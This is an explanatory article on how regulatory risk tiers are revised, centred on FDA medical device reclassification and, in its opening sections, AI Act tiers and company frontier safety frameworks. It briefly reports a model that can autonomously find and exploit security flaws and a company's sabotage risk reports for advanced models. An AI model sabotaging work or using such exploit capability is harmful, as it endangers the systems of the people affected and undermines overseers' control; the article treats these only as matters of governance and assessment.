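# Revising AI risk tiers as evidence accumulates, and what medical device classification shows

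## What a risk tier is and how it can change

A risk tier is a category in a regulatory scheme that determines how strict the requirements on a product are. United States law treats both elastic bandages and breast implants as medical devices, but they are in different tiers. The maker of the implant must give clinical evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates devices, before selling it. The maker of the bandage mostly has to register, list the product and label it properly. Similar schemes now cover artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act puts some uses of AI in a high-risk tier, and the companies that build the most capable models have written their own tiers. Under each scheme, somebody had to assign products to tiers before knowing how much harm they would do, so each scheme needs a way to correct those assignments.

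"Tier" is the general term, and "class" is the term for a tier in US device law. A "threshold" is a point on a scale, such as the computation used to train a model or the model's skill at a dangerous task, at which a product moves from one tier to the next. Many tiers have no threshold because legislators defined them by lists or left them to expert judgement.

### Why regulators sort before they know

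The most obvious reason to use tiers is the number of products. Sarata (2023), in *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, an overview for the US Congress, counts more than 190,000 distinct devices under FDA's authority, which the agency has grouped into about 1,700 types. Devices of the same type, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, are similar enough in safety and effectiveness that the same controls suit them all. FDA classifies each type once, so manufacturers can look up their duties before spending money on development, and competitors selling the same type of device face the same rules. The drawback is that a tier fits individual products less closely, since the best and worst products of a type carry the same label.

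A new kind of product has no record of use, so its first placement is partly a guess. Congress dealt with this in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 by making class III, the strictest, the default for devices that came to market later. FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* says these devices start there "regardless of the risk they pose" unless they are substantially equivalent to a type that already has a lower class. FDA's *Regulatory Controls* also gives insufficient information as a separate ground for class III. Before placing a device in class I, FDA must find that it has enough information to support doing so. Class III therefore includes both devices that experts know to be dangerous and devices that nobody yet knows enough about.

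The AI Act has roughly the opposite default. A use of AI that legislators did not foresee generally carries no high-risk duties until somebody brings it within the high-risk rules. Makers and waiting patients bear the burden of the regulator's ignorance under the device default, while the people harmed by an unforeseen use bear it under the AI default. Which default is better depends a good deal on how many new products turn out to be harmless, and the European Commission says on its *AI Act* page that most AI systems pose limited or no risk.

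### The three US device classes

Class I is for low-risk devices, such as elastic bandages. These devices need only meet general controls, which apply to almost every device: makers must register the factory, list the product, label it adequately, follow good manufacturing practice and report injuries. Most class I devices need no FDA review before sale. Some are also exempt from certain general controls, and the regulation for manual toothbrushes lists the ones their makers may skip.

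Class II covers moderate risk, and Sarata gives the stethoscope as an example. The maker must also meet special controls, which are requirements FDA writes for one device type, such as a performance standard, a patient registry or a particular warning label. Most class II devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker notifies FDA at least 90 days before marketing and shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must show with data that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. In 2017, FDA cleared 3,173 devices this way, 82% of all the devices it cleared or approved that year.

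Class III is for high-risk devices, such as the silicone gel-filled breast implant. The maker needs premarket approval (PMA) and normally submits clinical studies to get it. FDA also inspects the factory, and it nominally has 180 days to decide, though reviews can run longer. In a PMA review, FDA judges directly whether the device is reasonably safe and effective, whereas in a 510(k) review it judges whether the device is similar enough to an earlier one. Moving a device type from class III to class II therefore changes what FDA judges as well as the amount of paperwork.

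### The tiers used for AI

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk levels. It bans the practices in the top level, unacceptable risk. The European Commission counts nine of these, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The second level, high risk, includes software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Many high-risk uses appear in Annex III, the Act's list of such uses. Other systems are high-risk because the AI is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot. The Act imposes mainly transparency duties for limited-risk systems and almost no duties for minimal-risk ones.

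General-purpose models have a separate tier because they can do many different tasks and so do not fit a list of uses. Some of them are classed as posing "systemic risk", usually because their training compute passes 10^25 operations, and their developers must assess and reduce the large-scale harms the models could cause. One product can fall under two tiers at once, since a recruitment tool may be a high-risk system built on a systemic-risk model. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI runs its systemic-risk process on covered models that it has deployed externally, and in some cases on models in internal use.

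AI companies set their own tiers in documents called frontier safety frameworks. These tiers are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model must have stronger safeguards. Announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the 2023 original as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, then Anthropic should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. It also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches "Critical", whether or not it plans a release. Google DeepMind (2025) uses "critical capability levels", to which it added a set of "tracked" levels in April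 2026.

These thresholds are harder to apply than they appear. Anthropic reports a "zone of ambiguity" around its biological threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous.

### Three kinds of revision

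People speak loosely of a technology being "re-tiered". The phrase covers three different acts, and they call for different evidence.

**Moving a product across a fixed line.** In August 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had done well enough in early tests that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. By September 1 it had run more evaluations, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. The threshold stayed fixed while the evidence about Astra changed. FDA makes the same kind of change when it moves a medical device type to another class because of new information about it, after a formal procedure.

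A system's risk tier can change because the tier's definition changes, even if nobody has learned anything new about the system. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act's definition of "safety component", which legislators thought was unclear and liable to make too many systems high-risk. A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. An AI feature that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient does not qualify just because it is part of a regulated product, though it might have counted as high-risk before. Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 to match more closely the threat it had in mind.

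**Changing the duties attached to a tier.** The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the duties for Annex III uses now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028 instead of August 2027. CV-sorting software is still in the high-risk tier, but the duties attached to that tier start sixteen months later, a change that a list of the products in each tier would not show.

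A test result can justify moving a product to another tier. To move the line between tiers, a regulator needs some reason to think that the old line tracked risk badly, and to change a tier's duties, it needs to know what they cost and prevent. Moving a product and moving a line are harder to tell apart when a tier is a list. When the Omnibus added AI "nudification" apps to the banned practices, legislators did both at once. Revisions are also hard to interpret when the same body places the products, draws the lines and sets the duties. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in the same month that Astra came near the Critical line. OpenAI later placed Astra above that line, but a company in its position could have moved the line instead.

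### Two errors and a rule for choosing between them

If a regulator puts a dangerous product in a low tier, people get hurt. If it puts a safe product in a high tier, the maker pays for unnecessary studies, and the product is delayed or never released. Sarata describes Congress as pulled between these two concerns throughout the history of device law. The first error is easier to notice. An injured patient can file a complaint or a lawsuit, but a patient who would have done better with a device that nobody developed usually doesn't know it. Public pressure therefore probably falls mostly on the first error, and manufacturers are left to complain about the second.

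A simple rule weighs one against the other. Let *p* be the probability that a product will cause a harm that strict duties would prevent, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of the duties, including the cost of delay. Without the duties society expects to lose *p* × *H*; with them it loses *C*. Strict duties are worth having when

*pH* > *C*,

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

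Suppose a hypothetical implant may have a hidden defect that would cause $2 billion of harm. Strict duties would avert that harm and cost $40 million, so they break even when the probability of a defect is 40/2,000, or 2%. Experts first estimate the probability at 5%, so the expected harm, *pH*, is $100 million. This exceeds the cost of the strict duties, so the implant belongs in the strict tier.

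Suppose researchers follow the early patients closely, in a study that would raise an alarm 90% of the time if the defect were real and 10% of the time if it were not. If no alarm comes, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a defect from 5% to (0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90), or about 0.6%. Suppose instead that the regulator has only a patchy system of injury reports, which would catch a real defect 30% of the time and has the same false alarm rate.

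| What the regulator learns | *p* | *pH* | Strict duties at $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate only | 5% | $100 million | Worth the cost |
| Close study, no alarm | 0.6% | $12 million | Not worth the cost |
| Close study, alarm | 32% | $643 million | Worth the cost |
| Patchy reports, no alarm | 3.9% | $79 million | Worth the cost |

The last row matters most in practice. When the reporting system is weak, an absence of reports barely changes *p*, and a regulator who took it as good news would lower the tier too soon.

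Adding a middle tier can change which tier has the lowest expected cost. Suppose special controls would cost $10 million and prevent 80% of the harm. At the first estimate of 5%, the expected total is $30 million, including $20 million of remaining harm, compared with $40 million for the strict tier. But FDA can use class II, its middle tier, only where it has enough information to write controls that work. Learning how a device fails, and how to guard against it, can therefore justify a lower tier even when *p* has not changed.

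The rule is crude because it treats harm and cost as sums of money and ignores that they fall on different people. For AI, *p* and *H* are often little better than guesses, although parts of *C* can be measured. Constantin, for example, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. A threshold is also only a stand-in for *pH*, so a model can cross it even when *pH* is low. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic's assessment of models that could speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

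### How a tier shapes the evidence about itself

A device's tier strongly affects what evidence people collect about it, but the rule doesn't account for this. A class III device normally comes with clinical studies, because its maker could not sell it without them. A class II device may come with little more than a comparison to its predicate, unless FDA's special controls require a registry or follow-up study. So if FDA has put a dangerous device in too low a tier, that placement may itself limit the data that would reveal the mistake.

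The strict tier also distorts the safety record. If a class III device causes few injuries, the device may be safe or the strict duties may be working, and injury counts alone cannot show which. A device that never passes review has no record of ordinary use.

The European Commission published its first review of the AI Act's lists in May 2026 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, found no immediate need to change Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. No provider had yet had to comply with the high-risk duties, so the reviewers had no experience of the tier in operation. By contrast, when Anthropic struggled to show that its models were still below a threshold for automating AI research, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than its Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

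## The legal procedure for reclassifying a medical device

To move a device to another class, FDA must follow a procedure set by Congress, even when it believes the original classification was a mistake. A federal appeals court enforced this requirement in 2014 in *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell*. FDA had cleared a knee implant as a class II device, then withdrew the clearance after an internal investigation found that the agency had departed from its own procedures. The court ruled against FDA because it had not used the reclassification procedure that Congress had written.

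### The powers and who can use them

The legal power that applies depends partly on whether a device type first went on sale before or after May 28, 1976, when the Medical Device Amendments became law. The section numbers below come from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

| Power | Who can start it | Advisory panel | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 513(e), new information | FDA or any interested person | Required | Moves a classified type to another class |
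| 513(f)(2), De Novo | A company with a novel device | Not required | Creates a new type in class I or II |
| 513(f)(3) | FDA, a manufacturer or an importer | Optional | Moves a type out of class III if it is there by default |
| 515(b) | FDA | Required | Makes a pre-1976 class III type go through premarket approval |
| 510(m) | FDA or any interested person | Not required | Frees a class II type from 510(k) review |

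Section 513(e) gives FDA its general power to reclassify devices. According to FDA's *Reclassification*, to move a device type from class II to class III, the agency must show that general and special controls together cannot reasonably assure safety and effectiveness, and to move it from class III to class II, it must show that they can. For a move to class I, general controls alone must be enough. FDA reclassifies whole device types, so when a company gets its device moved to a lower class, its competitors' devices of that type move too.

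FDA's power to reclassify a device depends on "new information". According to its proposed order *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2019), courts let this include a reevaluation of old data if medical science or the agency's legal powers have changed since. But the evidence must be scientifically valid and public. FDA may not rely on trade secrets or on the contents of a pending premarket approval application, so it can hold relevant data that it cannot use. It must answer a reclassification petition within 180 days, but no similar deadline applies when it acts on its own initiative.

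The De Novo route lets a company whose device is new but not especially dangerous ask FDA to place it in class I or II instead of the default class III. When Congress created the route in 1997, the company first had to file a 510(k) notification and wait for FDA to find that the device was not equivalent to anything on sale. Since 2012 it can skip that step if it sees no existing device that could serve as a suitable predicate. Sarata explains that a company asking for class II must also draft the special controls and say how they would make the device reasonably safe. FDA has 120 days to decide. If it agrees, the company can sell the device and competitors can use it as a predicate for their own 510(k) notifications, so the first company does much of the work of defining a tier that its rivals then use. The personal genomics company 23andMe used this route for a genetic test for the risk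 of hereditary thrombophilia, a clotting disorder. Tests of that type are now in class II, with extensive labelling requirements.

Section 513(f)(3) covers post-1976 device types that are still in class III by default. The petitioner has to show that the type meets the legal definition of a lower class, and FDA can choose whether to consult a panel. When the agency revised its classification procedures in 2018, one commenter argued that every proposal should go to a panel. FDA (2018) replied that Congress had required panels under some powers and left them optional under others. The agency generally considers calling a panel when a matter is of significant public interest or needs outside expertise.

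Under section 515(b), FDA can require premarket approval (PMA) for class III device types that were on sale before 1976. Until it does, makers can sell these devices through 510(k) clearance. When FDA proposes the requirement, it must invite anyone with new information to request a different class. After a panel meeting and public comment, FDA either finalises the requirement, with findings on the risk that approval would reduce and the benefit of the device, or drops it and begins a reclassification. Premarket approval costs both FDA and companies far more than 510(k) clearance. *Medical Devices* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put FDA's average cost of reviewing a submission in 2005 at about $18,200 for a 510(k) and $870,000 for a PMA. The standard fees for companies in 2009 were $3,693 for a 510(k) and $200,725 for a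 PMA.

Section 510(m) lets FDA exempt a type of class II device from 510(k) review if it finds that notification before sale is not needed to assure safety and effectiveness. Makers then no longer have to wait for clearance, though the special controls still apply. Because the type stays in class II, a count of reclassifications will miss the change.

### Surgical staplers, from proposal to final order

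Surgeons use internal staplers to cut and join tissue in the bowel, lungs and other organs. FDA put them in class I in 1988, along with other manual surgical instruments, because surgeons had used them for many years and general controls seemed sufficient. In 1994 it exempted 148 class I devices from 510(k) review, including staplers. A 2019 review linked staplers and staples to reports of hundreds of deaths and thousands of injuries, according to *FDA reclassifies surgical staplers, staples after review links devices to injuries*, a news report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

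On April 24, 2019, FDA proposed under section 513(e) to move internal staplers to class II and require premarket review again. FDA described the staplers' benefits, such as shorter operations, and their risks, including bleeding, sepsis and leaks where staples had failed to hold. It proposed special controls to address those risks. Staplers for closing skin would stay in class I, so the two kinds needed separate entries in the regulations.

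The advisory panel met on May 30 and unanimously supported class II, but questioned some of the details. In its final order of October 2021, FDA dropped cancer recurrence from the list of risks because little evidence tied it directly to stapler failures. It kept a test of whether the materials irritate tissue, though some panel members thought the stapler touched the patient too briefly to need one. FDA narrowed a proposed warning against using staplers on large blood vessels to the aorta alone, partly because panel members wanted to leave room for surgeons' judgement. It also added electrical and software requirements for powered staplers. The panel had been divided on a patient registry, and FDA did not require one, though it would have been one way to find out later whether the new controls work.

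FDA received seven sets of comments on the proposal and two more on a related guidance document, and all the commenters supported the change. MedTech Dive reported that two large manufacturers, Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic, also broadly supported it. The comment period closed after two months, on June 24, 2019, but FDA took another 27 months to issue the final order, probably in part because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Very little of the time was spent on steps that involve the public. FDA then gave manufacturers 180 days before it would enforce the requirements, according to Bariatric News.

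### What changed in 2012 and 2018

Until July 2012, FDA had to write a regulation each time it used section 513(e) or 515(b). Federal rulemaking requires an agency to propose a regulation, take comments and answer them, and it often also involves an economic analysis and a White House review. To speed up decisions, Congress told FDA in the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act to instead use administrative orders, which are outside the ordinary rulemaking procedure.

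As written, the new procedure is not much shorter than the old one. FDA must still publish a proposal and consider comments. Congress also added a mandatory panel meeting under both powers and required FDA to publish the number and type of devices it reclassifies each year, which lets the public check how often the agency acts.

FDA took more than six years to update its regulations to match the 2012 procedure. It proposed the changes in March 2014 and issued the final rule in December 2018. Most of the rule restates that procedure, but it also explains how FDA can start a reclassification itself under section 513(f)(3). FDA publishes a proposed order, consults a panel if it chooses, considers comments and publishes a final order. The rule confirms that under section 513(e) a device type can move from any class to any other. When a panel recommends moving a type to class II, it must now advise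 whether to exempt the type from 510(k) review.

FDA had also wanted to rewrite the definitions of the three classes. It dropped the plan after many commenters feared that the new wording would push more devices into class III, while others thought it would allow high-risk devices into lower classes. Some also questioned whether FDA could lawfully put implants or life-supporting devices below class III. FDA answered that it could, as long as it explained which special controls were necessary and how they would make the device reasonably safe.

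### The devices sold before 1976

When FDA's device programme began in the late 1970s, FDA let more than 170 class III device types go through 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval. According to FDA's *515 Program Initiative*, this was supposed to be temporary, until FDA examined each type and either moved it to a lower class or called for premarket approval applications. But the arrangement had no end date. In June 2012, makers of such devices could still use 510(k) until FDA issued a final regulation for their type (FDA, 2012).

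In 1990, Congress told FDA to collect safety and effectiveness data on the remaining device types and to decide by December 1995 which of them belonged in class III. FDA's 1994 plan, which had no completion dates, divided 117 types into three groups. FDA would call for approval applications for 15 types with serious unresolved problems, order more data on 58, and deal with 44 little-used types in a single regulation.

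GAO found that in fiscal years 2003 to 2007 FDA cleared 228 class III submissions through 510(k), covering 24 device types. In October 2008, FDA could still clear 20 of those types that way. The class III submissions were more likely than those in lower classes to be for implantable devices or devices that sustained life or posed a significant risk. Each cleared device could serve as a predicate for the next, so a company in 2008 might compare its product with the twentieth version of something sold before 1976. FDA officials told GAO that they meant to finish the work but did not say when.

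In 2009, 26 device types were still undecided. Davis (2009) reported in *FDA to Complete “Unfinished Business” of Device Classification & Call for PMAs* that in April the FDA ordered makers of 25 types to submit their safety and effectiveness data, including unfavourable data, by August 7. Two years later, GAO told Congress that progress "has been limited".

The final decisions listed in FDA's *515 Project Status* allow a rough test of the 2012 reform. FDA settled seven of the 26 device types by regulation in 2011 and 2012, then 17 by order between 2013 and 2016, and the last two in 2018 and 2019. The rate rose from 3.5 a year in the first period to a little over four in the second. This small gain is hard to credit to the new procedure, since the types differed in difficulty and FDA had begun collecting evidence on all of them before 2012.

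The last decision came 43 years after the Amendments. Incentives probably had a lot to do with the delay. These older devices stayed on the cheaper route until FDA acted, so their makers were better off waiting. The maker of a novel device, by contrast, has good reason to press for a decision, because the device stays in the strict tier until FDA acts.

### Is the power used too rarely and too late?

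Legal critics have argued that FDA reclassifies devices rarely, late and unpredictably. The yearly tables that Congress required, which now run to the end of 2025, support the claim that reclassification is rare. FDA counts 43 reclassifications in 13 years, but it counts by product code, so four kinds of blood lancet appear as four entries. If entries under the same regulation are counted once, the total is 35.

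| Years | Entries moved down | Entries moved up | Regulations involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 20 | 3 | 19 |
| 2017–2019 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2020–2021 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2022–2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

That is fewer than three a year, out of about 1,700 device types. At least 15 of the 35 came from the pre-1976 backlog, so in those cases FDA was finishing old work rather than responding to a recent change in the evidence. The pace has been slower since, with 10 regulations in the six years from 2020, six of which concern laboratory tests for viruses.

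A low count does not prove failure, because most types may already be in the right class. The tables also leave out De Novo decisions, through which many novel devices avoid class III. The small number of upward moves, which involve only six of the 35 regulations, is more worrying. Manufacturers often have reason to petition for a lower class but seldom for a higher one, so upward moves depend mostly on FDA, and the law does not require the agency to re-examine types on a schedule. Critics have proposed reviewing class III types every two years and class II types every four.

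The criticism that reclassification comes too late is also well supported. Internal staplers spent 33 years in class I, and surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse reached class III about 17 years after its risks first became apparent. In 1985, a federal appeals court said that FDA acted on classification "at a pace fairly described as glacial". The stapler case suggests that the 2012 reform did not end the delays.

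The complaint that reclassification is unpredictable is harder to test. Critics rely largely on a few court cases, two of them decades old. In the 1980s FDA proposed moving rigid gas-permeable contact lenses out of class III, then withdrew the proposal and dismissed the studies it had relied on. It later moved a group of absorbable sutures to class II by generalizing from existing brands to future competitors, which it had refused to do for the lenses. Courts upheld both decisions, and in the suture case the judge asked only whether FDA had "some evidence" on its side. The complaint is plausible because the regulations list the kinds of evidence that count but do not say how much is enough. The tables cannot settle it because they record only what FDA moved, not the petitions it refused or the proposals it abandoned.

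### How the European Union does it

The European Union classifies devices by general rules instead of a list of device types like FDA's. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), and 22 rules in Annex VIII sort devices into them by features such as whether a device enters the body, how long it stays there, whether it needs a power source and what its maker intends it to do. The manufacturer applies the rules, and if several fit, the strictest one counts. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to certify devices, must also be involved. If it disagrees with the manufacturer about the class, a national authority decides.

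Under this system a novel device has a class from the start, so the EU has less need for a De Novo route. But the rules may fit a particular product badly, so Article 51 of the Regulation lets the European Commission override them. The Commission can reclassify a device or a group of devices for reasons of public health, based on new scientific evidence or on information from the monitoring of devices on the market. It can act on its own initiative or at a member state's request, but companies have no right of petition like the one in US law. The Commission must consult a group of national experts, and it decides by implementing act, a binding measure that a committee of member states votes on first.

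In December 2022 the Commission used this power on machines sold for non-medical purposes. It put brain stimulators in class III and placed fat-removal equipment and most skin-treatment lasers in class IIb. The ordinary rules would have left all of these in class I, because the stricter rules for powered devices apply to those meant for treatment or diagnosis.

Legislators can also change the classification rules, which reclassifies many devices at once. Under the EU's older device law, much stand-alone software was in class I, and its makers could declare its compliance themselves. Rule 11 of the 2017 Regulation puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An app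 that helps doctors interpret scans could therefore move up one or more classes without anyone having found a new danger in it.

An implementing act can make an exception to Annex VIII but cannot amend it. The Commission therefore had to propose new legislation in December 2025 to simplify the Regulation, including by putting some software in lower classes. The proposal will not change any device's class unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt it.

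## The evidence regulators use to reclassify devices

FDA has to base a reclassification on "valid scientific evidence", a term defined in section 860.7 of its device regulations. The definition covers five kinds of evidence (FDA, 2012): well-controlled investigations, partially controlled studies, trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. The evidence must also be good enough for qualified experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the device is safe and effective. FDA wrote the section in 1978, and it was still in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal rules, in July 2026 (*Medical Device Classification Procedures*, 2026).

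Manufacturers may submit any evidence, but FDA does not accept isolated case reports, random experience or unsupported opinions as proof that a device is safe or effective. It may still use such material, including a few injury reports, to identify a device whose safety is questionable. If manufacturers fail to produce adequate evidence, FDA can count that failure as a reason to place the device in class III.

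Under this rule, a device is safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as labelled, and effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. FDA normally expects well-controlled investigations as proof of effectiveness, though it can accept other evidence. The rule sets no such preference for proof of safety, so FDA has more room to rely on experience there.

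### What each kind of evidence can show

A well-controlled clinical study compares patients who receive the device with patients who receive no treatment, a placebo or an established treatment, or with past records of similar patients. The comparison lets researchers separate the device's effect from the normal course of the disease. These studies are expensive and often enrol too few patients to reveal rare failures. A manufacturer also has little reason to pay for a study of an old device type, because reclassification would also move its competitors' devices to the lower class.

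A device's legal status can also make evidence harder to collect. Surgeons use pedicle and lateral mass screws to stabilise the bones of the neck. According to *The FDA Reclassification of Cervical Pedicle and Lateral Mass Screws*, FDA placed these screws in class II only in 2019, nearly 35 years after it first classified pedicle screw systems. Lawsuits and a shortage of data delayed the decision. Some of the supporting data came from early adopters who had put screws meant for the middle and lower back into patients' necks, a use FDA had not authorised. Such experience can count as valid evidence, but early adopters may be more skilled than the surgeons who follow them.

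FDA's second source, adverse event reports, costs much less. Since 1984 manufacturers and importers have had to tell FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. In 1990 Congress extended reporting duties to distributors, hospitals and nursing homes. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The reports help FDA spot unexpected kinds of failure. FDA cannot calculate a rate of harm from them, because many events go unreported and the database does not record how often people use each device. A report also doesn't establish that the device caused the injury.

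Recalls are usually better evidence of a defect, because a manufacturer or FDA has examined the problem and decided to act. FDA numbers recalls in the opposite direction from device classes, so Class I is the most serious. A Class I recall means the device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. A Class II recall means the harm is temporary or reversible, or that serious harm is unlikely.

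Recall counts depend on how many devices are in use and for how long. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* covers 3,194 devices that FDA cleared between 2008 and 2023. Manufacturers recalled 197 of them, 11 in the most serious class. The recall rate peaked at 13.2% for devices cleared in 2013 and fell for those cleared since 2020, but the newer devices have also had less time to fail. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, cites 113 of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009, 80 of which involved devices cleared through 510(k). FDA clears far more devices through 510(k) than it approves through premarket approval, so this does not show that a cleared device is more likely to fail than an approved one.

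Under section 522 of the device law, FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device already on sale. The study can measure the rate of harm because it can follow a known group of patients, including those who do well. Registries, which record the patients who receive a device at participating hospitals, can also measure this rate, and can run for much longer. But doctors choose which patient gets which device, so a brand they prefer for very sick patients may look worse than it is. FDA has set up the National Evaluation System for health Technology to combine registry data with electronic health records and insurance claims.

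Expert panels don't produce new data, and FDA's rules require them to apply the agency's definition of valid evidence. Panel members can add practical knowledge that studies often leave out, such as whether a surgeon would notice a fault in time. But if nobody has done the relevant study, the panel has to work without it, just as FDA does.

### What FDA relied on for the 26 backlog devices

The last 26 device types left over from before 1976 are a good test of how FDA uses this evidence, because doctors had been using them for more than 30 years when FDA decided their class. *Medical device risk (re)classification* (Mooghali, Rathi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed all 26 decisions. FDA kept ten types in class III, moved ten to class II, and divided each of the other six into two parts, which it put in different classes.

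| | Kept in class III | Moved to class II | Split | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device types | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 |
| For heart and circulation | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Implanted | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Life-sustaining | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Any earlier Class I or II recall | 6 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Earlier recall in the most serious class | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Section 522 study ordered | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Panel advice matched the outcome | 10 | 9 | 6 | 25 |

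Mooghali and colleagues found no decision in FDA's published reasons that rested on a newly conducted clinical study. FDA had instead reviewed existing evidence, as the 2012 law required. Robust data were often missing, even for devices that doctors had used widely for decades. These gaps are not very surprising, since makers had been selling the devices through 510(k) clearance, usually without clinical evidence.

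FDA could still move devices to a lower class because its definition of valid evidence includes significant human experience. It did this with equipment for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when a patient's lungs or heart fail. ECMO keeps people alive, but FDA concluded that its clinical use was well established and that there was no evidence of serious safety concerns. It put the equipment in class II, with special controls that include materials tests, tests in living subjects and specific labelling.

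FDA split a group of blood pumps called non-roller-type pumps into two classes because the evidence was stronger for one use than for another. It put pumps for heart bypass in class II because it thought laboratory tests and labelling could control risks such as stroke. Makers must show in the laboratory, for instance, that a pump does not create clots or gas bubbles. Other manufacturers had won clearance for pumps that temporarily support a failing heart by comparing them with these bypass pumps. FDA found that the heart-support pumps differed significantly from the bypass pumps and that there was too little evidence they were safe and effective, so it put them in class III.

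Recalls seem to have had less influence than one might expect. FDA moved down or split 12 of the 18 types with earlier recalls (67%) and four of the eight without (50%). The most serious recalls may have mattered more. FDA kept four of the eight types with such recalls in class III, compared with six of the 18 types without them, and it cited recalls when it kept automated defibrillators there. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Regulators could also reasonably discount some recalls, since one manufacturer's bad batch is weak evidence about a whole device type.

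The intra-aortic balloon pump is the most troubling case. Doctors thread a balloon into the body's main artery, where it inflates and deflates in time with the heartbeat to help a weak heart. The pump was one of the 16 device types that FDA moved down or split. It had 18 recalls in the most serious class before that decision and another 69 afterwards. These counts do not account for the number of pumps in use or the length of each period. They also do not show that the new classification caused the later recalls, because a premarket approval review might have missed the same faults. Still, despite the 18 earlier recalls, FDA did not order a section 522 study for the pump or any of the other 15 types, so it had to rely mainly on injury reports and recalls to find out whether its decisions had been right.

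The panels' advice matched FDA's decision for 25 of the 26 device types. In the one exception, the panel gave its advice before the release of substantial evidence that changed the decision. The high rate of agreement could mean that FDA defers to its panels, or that both reached the obvious conclusion from the same limited material, but in either case the panels offered little independent check on weak data.

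Mooghali and colleagues suggest that FDA require two independent clinical studies before a panel meets. That would give panels better evidence, but FDA took ten years to finish the backlog even without new studies, and somebody would have to pay for them. Their other proposals look more practical. When FDA moves a device type with very serious recalls to a lower class, it could explain why publicly, order a follow-up study, and decide in advance what results would send the type back to class III. It could also reconsider any class II device that reaches a set number of serious recalls. This would cost little because FDA already has the recall data, though the number would need to be adjusted for how widely doctors use each device.

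### The scoring system of the 1990s

FDA had already tried to decide by numbers in the 1990s, for devices at the other end of the risk scale. In 1989 its staff built a Device Priority Model to help set priorities. FDA's *Medical Devices; Proposed Reclassification and Exemption From Premarket Notification* (1995) gives the formula, which combines six ratings into a score between 0 and 100:

score = 0.38*D* + 0.30*S* + 0.12*L* + 0.08*U* + 0.08*B* + 0.04*E*

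*D*, *S* and *L* are the frequencies of deaths, serious injuries and less serious injuries. Each counts as 100 if it is high, 50 if it is medium and 0 if it is low. *U*, *B* and *E* stand for frequency of use, health benefit and effectiveness, and are scored in reverse, so low use counts as 100. FDA reasoned that if two device types cause the same number of deaths each year, the one used less often is more dangerous per use. The formula therefore roughly corrected for use, unlike a plain count of reports.

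In 1994 FDA sorted all devices into three tiers, separate from the three legal classes, according to how closely it needed to review them. Tier 1 devices needed only a check of their labelling and intended use. They had a score below 30 "and/or" no death reports and ten or fewer injury reports in the previous three years. The "and/or" makes it unclear whether a device type had to pass both tests. If the score alone was enough, a type with a medium frequency of deaths could qualify, since it could score as low as 19.

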